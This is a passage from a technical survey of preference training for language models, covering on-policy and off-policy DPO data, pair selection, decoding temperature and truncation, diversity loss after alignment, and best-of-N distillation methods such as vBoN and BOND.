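Llama-2 learned much more from its own responses than from those of other models. The smaller Llama-3.2 did slightly better with responses from Gemma, a model nine times its size, than with its own. For both models, pairs of responses from a single source worked better than most pairs from two sources, probably because two models' responses differ in many ways unrelated to quality. When Gemma's response was always the preferred one, the trained models picked up stylistic differences between the sources, such as the use of emojis.

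Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) extend the comparison to several languages in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM-9B on 20,000 prompts in seven European languages, first with 64 of its own responses to each prompt (on-policy) and then with responses from aya-3B (off-policy). With on-policy data from all the languages together, scores on a set of structured tasks rose in five languages, stayed level in Dutch and fell in Italian. With off-policy data, they rose in four and fell in three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on whether the model wrote the responses, not on how good the responses are. The evidence for this is thin. Averaged over the seven languages, the gains were about 0.4 points with on-policy data and 0.2 with off-policy data. The off-policy responses also came from a model a third of the size, so they may have been worse. A test with a stronger outside model would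 separate the two explanations.

Generating new on-policy pairs throughout training may not help. On Danish tasks, EuroLLM gained about 0.6 points from the fixed dataset but showed no clear gain from online DPO. Zhang and colleagues, who tested only one language, suggest that online training amplified the reward model's biases. But the online version chose from 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so weaker pairs could also be the cause.

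### Mixing the two sources

If on-policy and off-policy data have different strengths, a developer might combine the two. Li and Khashabi drew half of their pairs from each source and kept the total number fixed. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Data | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 27.9 |
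| On-policy | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Policy-difference-guided sampler | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

The simple mixture did best, and did so again on a second dataset, HelpSteer2. The sampler of Shi and colleagues helped the Tülu model but not Llama, which suggests that its faster theoretical convergence does not carry over reliably to real models. Of the proportions Li and Khashabi tried, equal shares gave the highest win rates. Keeping only the best 40 per cent of the off-policy pairs and combining them with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved the result further.

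*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that a smaller share of on-policy data can be enough if the preferred responses are already good. On the same Tülu model, replacing 10 per cent of the data with on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were of high quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Raising the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain in either case. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics also rose slightly, while a truthfulness score fell by about two points in the high-quality case.

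### Choosing a pair from many samples

A developer who samples several responses to each prompt has to decide how varied they should be. Developers usually control this with the sampling temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides every logit before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at $\tau = 1$, they have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 at $\tau = 0.7$, and 0.75 and 0.25 at $\tau = 2$. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied but also makes mistakes more likely. This temperature affects only the training data, since the deployment temperature is set separately.

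Li and Khashabi tested higher temperatures on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. The win rate after training was 26.9 per cent at a temperature of 1, 26.8 at 2 and 26.2 at 3. The average score on eight other benchmarks fell from 60.2 to 58.8, and the reward model's average rating of the samples also fell. Explicitly asking the model for a different answer each time lowered the win rate further, to 21.4 per cent. Their ordinary on-policy runs, at a temperature of 0.7, reached 27.3 per cent. Variety seems to help only if the additional responses are good, which may be why adding responses from other capable models improved the mixture more than adding randomness to one model. The best temperature may also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B, but published no comparison of settings.

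A common way to choose a pair is to take the response with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. Sampling more responses both improves the preferred response and widens the reward gap within the pair, so if results improve, it's unclear which change helped. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the two effects by sorting five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers, then varying the preferred or rejected response while keeping the other's tier fixed.

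| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while making the rejected response worse, from high to worst, raised it by only 2.9. In a further test with the preferred responses fixed, nearly doubling the reward gap between them and the rejected responses added 1.4 points in one dataset, and more than tripling it added 0.8 in another. Khaki and colleagues, whom the paper cites, had also found little difference between rejecting the worst response and rejecting a random one.

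The paper also analyses an extreme case in which the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current policy. While margins are small, the weight on each pair is close to one half, so the average push against the rejected responses is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0$$

The rejected responses thus cancel out to a first approximation, leaving supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses with a KL penalty. The two procedures gave similar win rates in the experiments, 37.6 per cent for this form of DPO and 35.8 per cent for supervised training on UltraFeedback.

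Kim and colleagues use a different theoretical model and reach a compatible conclusion about good preferred responses. In their simplified problem, the policy guesses a number by drawing from a bell curve. They compare ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$ guesses. When the policy's average guess is far from the right answer, relative to the spread of its guesses, choosing the best of $K$ speeds up learning by giving a stronger gradient and a more sharply curved loss. When the average is close, the curvature is lower than with ordinary pairs, so the advantage is no longer clear. They then trained the Tülu model on real data, replacing the preferred responses with the best of its own samples. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, and in 58.6 per cent after a second round.

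Other results suggest that the contrast between the responses matters more. Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with supervised training on only the highest-scoring of the 64 responses. For aya-3B, supervised training lowered the scores in all seven languages, by between 4.5 and 10.5 points when they trained on all the languages together, while DPO kept every score within 0.6 points of its original value. This suggests that the rejected response matters, but the learning rate was 40 times higher in supervised training than in DPO, which could account for much of the drop in scores.

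Huang and Goyal measure contrast in a more specific way. They argue that a useful pair differs a great deal in quality and little in anything else. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with a reward difference of 1, 200 edits and a log-probability difference of 30 scores 0.001. With the same reward difference, 400 edits and a log-probability difference of 61, it would score half as much.

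Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. The researchers then used DCRM to choose pairs. They took the pair with the highest DCRM from the 25 ordered combinations of five samples, instead of the best and worst responses. The win rate rose from 22.8 to 24.8 per cent for Llama-3.2 trained on its own samples, but only from 22.36 to 22.41 per cent for Llama-2. The gains were larger for pairs from two different models, but in that comparison the new method could choose among five samples from each model, while the original had only one.

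The formula itself is less well supported than the general idea. When Huang and Goyal removed the edit distance from the selection rule for Llama-2, the length-corrected win rate rose to 24.0 per cent, though scores on two other benchmarks fell. Removing the reward difference lowered the win rate to 14.8 per cent, so similarity alone is a poor basis for choosing pairs. This helps to reconcile DCRM with the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, in which similar responses caused likelihood displacement. Two refusals of the same request usually have almost the same reward, so their DCRM would be low despite their similarity.

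DCRM takes no account of absolute quality, which conflicts with the view in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred response dominates. Two excellent responses get the same score as two terrible ones if the differences within each pair are the same. Training on pairs in which the preferred response always came from Gemma, the stronger model, left Llama-3.2 worse than before, which also counts against that view. The results may differ partly because the two studies varied different things. The quality tiers span responses from many models, so there was a lot to gain from a better preferred response. DCRM mostly chooses among samples from one model, whose quality varies less, so irrelevant differences within a pair may matter more.

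The best reward gap between the paired responses is also unsettled. Zhang and colleagues follow a rule from earlier work on English, which pairs the best response with one whose reward is about two standard deviations below the average, instead of with the very worst. If the rewards of 64 responses follow a bell curve, only one or two lie below that point, so the rule will usually pick one of the worst few responses. The rule makes a larger difference when a few samples are broken or off-topic and score far below the rest, because it avoids rejected responses that the model could already tell apart from a good answer.

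## Temperature and other decoding settings after preference training

After preference training, a developer still has to choose a decoding procedure. The weights and the text so far determine the probability of every next token, but the same probabilities can produce predictable answers under one setting and varied but error-prone answers under another. Preference training makes the choice harder because it usually concentrates probability on fewer responses.

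### How the methods differ

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature τ, then draws a token at random from the resulting distribution. Dividing the logits by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so sampling at a temperature close to zero is nearly the same as greedy decoding.

Temperatures above 1 are risky because vocabularies are large. Suppose ten sensible tokens share 99 per cent of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the other 1 per cent. At a temperature of 1.2 the unsuitable tokens together get 8 per cent, and at 1.5 they get 44 per cent, although each of them is still very unlikely. The chance of drawing at least one unsuitable token in a 20-token response rises from 18 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 82 per cent at 1.2. At 0.7 it is less than 0.1 per cent.

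Truncation methods discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. The table shows how many tokens remain in three invented cases.

| Method | One favourite (0.92, then eight tokens at 0.01) | Five equal tokens (0.20 each) | Favourite with a long tail (0.40, then thirty tokens at 0.02) |
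|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 26 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the thirty tokens in the last column are all good, min-p wrongly removes them, and if they are all bad, top-p wrongly keeps 25 of them. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that each rule assumes where the good tokens end. Top-k cuts off after a fixed number of tokens, top-p at a fixed cumulative probability, and min-p at a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability.

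Beam search compares longer stretches of text. It keeps several partial responses, called beams, extends each with possible next tokens, and retains those with the highest total probability. Suppose a response starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). A has two continuations with probability 0.5 each. B has one continuation with probability 0.8 and ten faulty ones with probability 0.02 each. Greedy decoding chooses A and ends with a response of probability 0.30. A search with two beams keeps both openings and finds a more probable response, which starts with B and has a total probability of 0.32.

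### Why preference training narrows output

Most evidence of narrowing comes from drawing many responses to one prompt and measuring how alike they are. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, did this with poems from successive training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Their diversity score, 100 per cent minus the average embedding similarity between responses, fell from 45.4 per cent for the pretrained model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO.

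Supervised fine-tuning thus removed more diversity than DPO, which halved what was left. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. For between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the answers after alignment all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that the role markers in chat templates also restrict a model's output, even at high temperatures.

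For the preference stage, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) trace the narrowing to the KL penalty in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer one response and 20 per cent prefer the other. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.39. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward over β. If the reference model finds the two responses equally likely, the odds are

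$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log 4}{\beta}\Big) = 4^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never produces the response that a fifth of the raters preferred. Weak preferences also become stronger. If raters choose one of two synonyms 55 per cent of the time, the policy uses it 88 per cent of the time.

The calculation describes the policy that exactly optimises the objective, and a real run may not reach that policy. But odds of a million to one require a margin of only 13.9, which is much smaller than the log-probability shifts of around 50 in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments.

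Whether the amplification does harm depends on why the raters disagree. If a fifth of them made a mistake, a policy that nearly always follows the majority is an improvement. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, where raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons and much of the disagreement is probably noise. But if the split reflects political views or literary taste, the policy misrepresents the people who supplied the labels.

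### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

The KL penalty does two jobs at once, as writing it out shows:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is large when the policy produces text that the reference model finds unlikely. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own coefficient α. The policy then maximises the average of

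$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

over its own responses. The steps that led to DPO also work here. Dividing by −α and normalising gives the optimal policy, and solving for the reward gives a quantity to put into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$$

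The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Setting α = β gives DPO. For the 80/20 split with an even reference model and β = 0.1, a larger α has the following effect:

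| α | α/β | Odds for the majority response | Share of the minority response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 32 to 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 20% |

At α = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split, but the reference model has little influence on it. If one response is 100 times as likely as another under the reference model, this raises its relative odds under the policy by a factor of only 1.6. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with values between these extremes.

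### Sequence-level and token-level temperature

The optimal SPL policy is the optimal DPO policy with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, whereas the usual temperature adjusts the probabilities separately at each token. The example with the openings A and B shows the difference at a temperature of 2.

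| Response | Original | Token-level | Sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.214 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.214 |
| B, good continuation | 0.32 | 0.174 | 0.221 |
| B, ten faulty continuations together | 0.08 | 0.275 | 0.350 |

Token-level temperature pushes the most likely response below two others because it has ten faulty alternatives at its second token. Sequence-level temperature always preserves the order of the responses, which Slocum and colleagues consider an important advantage, but in this example it gives the faulty responses even more probability than token-level temperature does. Nonsensical sequences vastly outnumber sensible ones, so an exact sequence-level temperature well above 1 could fill the output with nonsense. The trained SPL models did not behave this way, even at a ratio of 11, probably because they learn from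 pairs of fluent responses and so are never trained to produce gibberish.

### What SPL changed in practice

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared SPL at ratios from 1 to 11 with DPO at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It also beat DPO combined with top-k, top-p or min-p in six of the nine, so a good truncation rule recovered some of the benefit without retraining. In one set of short stories about a doctor, DPO reused the same name and family relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words.

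The mathematics experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and used UltraFeedback pairs. The models made 128 attempts at each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions, and 200 from the harder MATH dataset. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, SPL solved 10 per cent more than DPO at 128 attempts and 4 per cent more than DPO at a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

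The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance of success in a single attempt. With 128 attempts, raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent on a hard problem raises this chance from 23 to 47 per cent. Lowering $p$ from 50 to 40 per cent on an easy problem makes almost no difference. More varied attempts can therefore solve more problems in total even if the average attempt is worse, but a user who wants one answer to an easy question is less likely to get a correct one.

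Slocum and colleagues measured calibration by comparing the probability a model gave to its multiple-choice answer with how often answers given that probability were correct. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, DPO made the model more overconfident than it was before preference training. Higher values of α/β reduced the calibration error to below its original level, and values slightly above 1 also raised accuracy. Adjusting the temperature at decoding can achieve much of this without retraining. When the answer is a single token, sequence-level and token-level temperature are the same operation, and it does not change which answer is most likely.

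### Rankings that change with the decoding method

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and its own method at temperatures of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The models summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4o-mini chose the better summary in each pair. As the temperature fell, DPO's results improved and PPO's worsened. The researchers suggest that PPO did worse because it had trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 1. DPO doesn't train on samples it generates during training, so it may leave more errors among the unlikely tokens, which are sampled less often at a low temperature.

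In the first tests of DPO on the same dataset, which used an older model, PPO instead did best at a temperature of 0, where it won 57 per cent of comparisons with human-written summaries and DPO won about 61 per cent. PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's as the temperature rose. The two results may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues compared the methods with each other, so PPO can do worse at a low temperature simply because the other methods improve more. On the HH dialogues, however, Xu and colleagues found the same ranking at all three temperatures, with DPO ahead of PPO.

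Beam search alone can change how well a DPO model performs. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with three values of β. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. In their theory, searching for likely text under a DPO policy is the same as searching for text with a high learned reward, so a wider search can find text that the reward wrongly scores highly. A developer can therefore cause overoptimisation after training by using too many beams.

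Comparing methods at one temperature measures the training method and the decoding setting together. If DPO wins at 0.25 and PPO wins at 1, neither result shows which loss is better. It is fairer to tune the temperature for each method on prompts separate from the test prompts, or to plot quality against diversity over a range of temperatures. Banayeeanzade and colleagues make the same argument about truncation rules, whose best temperatures also differ. The temperature should still suit the intended use, since a setting that gives the best single summary may be poor for drawing 128 attempts at a proof.

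### A rival explanation: raters prefer familiar text

Slocum and colleagues' account needs no flaw in the labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that the labels themselves favour conventional writing, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and model it by adding the reference model's log-probability to the true reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + b \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

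Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + b/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Only the first factor affects the relative probabilities of equally good responses. If $b = \beta$, a response that was three times as likely as an equally good one becomes nine times as likely.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both responses had the same correctness rating. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the response that a pretrained model assigned a higher probability, with an estimated $b$ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. The effect is evident, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The size of $b$ is also hard to interpret because the estimate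 uses log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the response. If the per-token figure is an average, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula for a response of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, which would sharpen the distribution over long responses only slightly.

The two explanations can both be true. With biased raters, the exponent on the reference model under SPL is $(\beta + b)/\alpha$, so setting $\alpha = \beta + b$ would restore the reference model's variety among equally good responses. Collecting more labels would not help, because a larger sample of biased judgements has the same bias.

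Zhang and colleagues instead tried to avoid the narrowing by changing the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, together with the probability of each. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. After DPO, the Tülu model's diversity was about 30 per cent with this method, compared with 10.8 per cent for a direct request. The advantage held at every temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

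Much of the gain from verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for a full list, using simple questions that have many correct answers. The table shows percentage coverage with up to 100 answers.

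| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's prompt | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| List, in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt (the original method) | 89.3 | 77.6 |

The original method did worse than a plain list in the user's prompt. Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth, and the position of the instruction often made a larger difference. These questions have short factual answers, so the result provides little evidence about poems, but it weakens the claim that the stated probabilities are essential.

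### What decoding can recover

The success of list prompts shows that preference training leaves much of a model's variety in its weights. How much of that variety decoding can recover depends on where the model ranks the good alternatives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguish two faults. In one, the model ranks good tokens above bad ones but gives nearly all the probability to the top few. In the other, it mixes good and bad tokens together in the ranking.

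The first fault can be partly repaired. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state, a cutoff rule given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved full validity and diversity. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and ordinary top-k, top-p and min-p failed because they put the cutoff in the wrong place. Without a good cutoff, temperature alone recovers little in longer texts. Suppose each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one above it and only the first two are valid. The model then makes an error 1 per cent of the time, but it splits its valid choices 91 to 9. That split has the same entropy as 1.36 equally likely options, instead of 2. After ten such choices, the model effectively uses about 2 per cent of the valid responses.

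No temperature or cutoff can repair the second fault, the mixing of valid and invalid tokens in the model's ranking, because these settings never change the order of the tokens. Repairing it requires information from outside that ranking. In open-ended writing, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a judge model to label tokens as valid and sampled only from those for the first two steps. This raised diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary method, top-k. Across the 14 models they tested, larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. They did not establish which stage of training causes the mixing.

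A developer can also have the model write a few keywords at a high temperature and then the response at a lower one, so that the ideas vary more than the wording. In *Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025), this method solved fewer of 182 programming problems than direct sampling at the first attempt (30 against 34) but more within ten attempts (55 against 48). The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with DPO on conversations annotated with keywords. Its responses were more coherent than those from ordinary DPO and received a higher reward at every level of diversity. Several measures of toxicity also rose, so preference training may have suppressed some responses for good reason.

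Retraining makes most sense when the policy has to represent a real division of opinion in single answers. In theory, the DPO optimum retains the minority view, and sequence-level temperature would bring it back. But at odds of a million to one, a developer would have to draw about a million responses to see it once, and raising the token temperature enough to recover it would ruin the text. SPL changes those odds during training. Other methods change the data or the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists DivPO, which selects rare, high-quality responses, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. For multiple-choice confidence or a list of baby names, changing the temperature or the prompt is simpler and worth trying first.

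## Best-of-N selection and training with the decoding procedure in mind

A developer with a reward model can also use it at decoding time. In best-of-N, the policy generates N separate responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. No weights change, but each answer takes about N times as much compute to generate.

### The effect of selection on the distribution

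Rank all possible responses to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's draws that score no higher than a given response. If no single response is likely and there are no ties, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the density of the best one is $N u^{N-1}$, and

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y) \approx N\, u(y)^{N-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

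With N = 4, best-of-N selection makes the top-ranked response four times as likely, halves the probability of a median response, and divides the probability of a response at the 10th percentile by 250. It cannot make any response more than N times as likely. DPO has no such limit. In run A, the preferred response became 148 times as likely.

Best-of-N beats a single draw from the reference model with probability N/(N + 1), assuming the reward used for selection also decides the winner. The N candidates and the opposing draw are N + 1 samples from the same model, so each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the opposing draw has it with probability 1/(N + 1).

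The KL divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ for the largest of N even draws is −1/N, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log N + (N-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\Big) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 4 the win rate is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and the divergence is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64.

| N | Win rate | KL divergence |
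|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They also proved that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Suppose a model has only two answers, each with probability one half, and one scores higher. Best-of-4 then has a divergence of 0.46 and a win rate of 72 per cent, counting a tie as half a win. However large N becomes, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 and the win rate can't exceed 75 per cent. Real prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France, behave similarly. Both formulas are accurate for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice.

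Best-of-N achieves a high win rate while staying close to the reference model. In an example with three responses, Beirami and colleagues found that its trade-off between win rate and KL divergence was very close to the best possible. The main drawback of best-of-N is the compute needed to generate N responses to every user prompt.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

The simplest way to avoid that cost is to run best-of-N on a set of prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning responses. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that this gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Their alternative, variational best-of-N (vBoN), minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$, averaging over the policy's own responses instead of the winners. Let $F(y)$ be the share of reference draws with a lower reward than $y$. Putting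 the best-of-N distribution into the objective shows that the policy should maximise a quantity that is at least

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Dividing by N − 1 gives the usual RLHF objective with $\log F$ as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1). Imitating best-of-4 therefore corresponds to β = 1/3, and imitating best-of-100 corresponds to β ≈ 0.01.

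This reward depends only on how a response ranks, so stretching the reward model's scale has no effect. The logarithm also rewards improvements to bad responses more than improvements to good ones. Moving from the 1st to the 10th percentile adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1.

Before training, the developer samples M responses to each prompt from the reference model and stores their scores. PPO then compares each new response's score with the stored scores to estimate $F$. N appears only as a coefficient, so imitating a larger N requires no more samples. Amini and colleagues usually set M to 200, but using 32 took ten minutes on one graphics processor and gave competitive results.

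They first trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward and running each method at several regularisation strengths. A run is on the Pareto front if no other run has both a better score and a lower KL divergence. The table shows how the runs on the front were divided among the fine-tuning methods. BoNBoN, another imitation method, combines supervised training on the best response with a contrastive loss on pairs of best and worst responses.

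| Method | Front for win rate and KL | Front for average reward and KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

DPO did well on win rate, which counts how often a response is better, but poorly on average reward, which also reflects how much better it is. vBoN did well on both. Best-of-N itself did better than every fine-tuned model. These shares don't show how far apart the methods were, and they depend partly on how many runs each method had.

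In a second test, Pythia-2.8B summarised Reddit posts with N = 100, and a larger reward model not used in training scored the summaries. Best-of-N again had the highest win rates and rewards, followed by vBoN. vBoN clearly beat PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but was about level with it at 0.75 and 1. In one published example, the summary scored 3.1 before training, 4.6 with PPO, 6.8 with vBoN and 9.2 with best-of-N. The researchers ran PPO at only one value of β in this test, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

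*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to imitate the same distribution but combines two measures of distance from it. Supervised training on the winners minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which can leave the policy too spread out, while the measure vBoN uses can make the policy collapse onto a few responses. In a summarisation test with N = 8, minimising an equal mixture of the two reduced both distances, and the policy's responses ranked about as high by reward as when training minimised only the vBoN measure.

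BOND also avoids large values of N by applying best-of-N repeatedly with a small N. Taking the best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as taking the best of four from the original, so ten rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. In the practical version, the policy generates one response and an anchor model, a moving average of recent policies, generates two. The policy's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, the same as its $\log F$ reward.

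On Gemma 7B, BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, did with any of four values of β from 0.001 to 1. Google used BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose β beforehand, but the effective N keeps growing during training, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

### Training a model for N draws

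Imitation improves a single draw, but a developer who can sample N responses for every user may want a different policy. Suppose every response from policy A beats 70 per cent of the reference model's draws. Policy B has a 0.3 probability of giving a response that beats 95 per cent of those draws, and otherwise gives one that beats only 40 per cent. The table shows how often each policy beats the reference model when the policy and the reference model use the same decoding procedure.

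| Procedure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 70% | 57% |
| Best of four | 24% | 63% |
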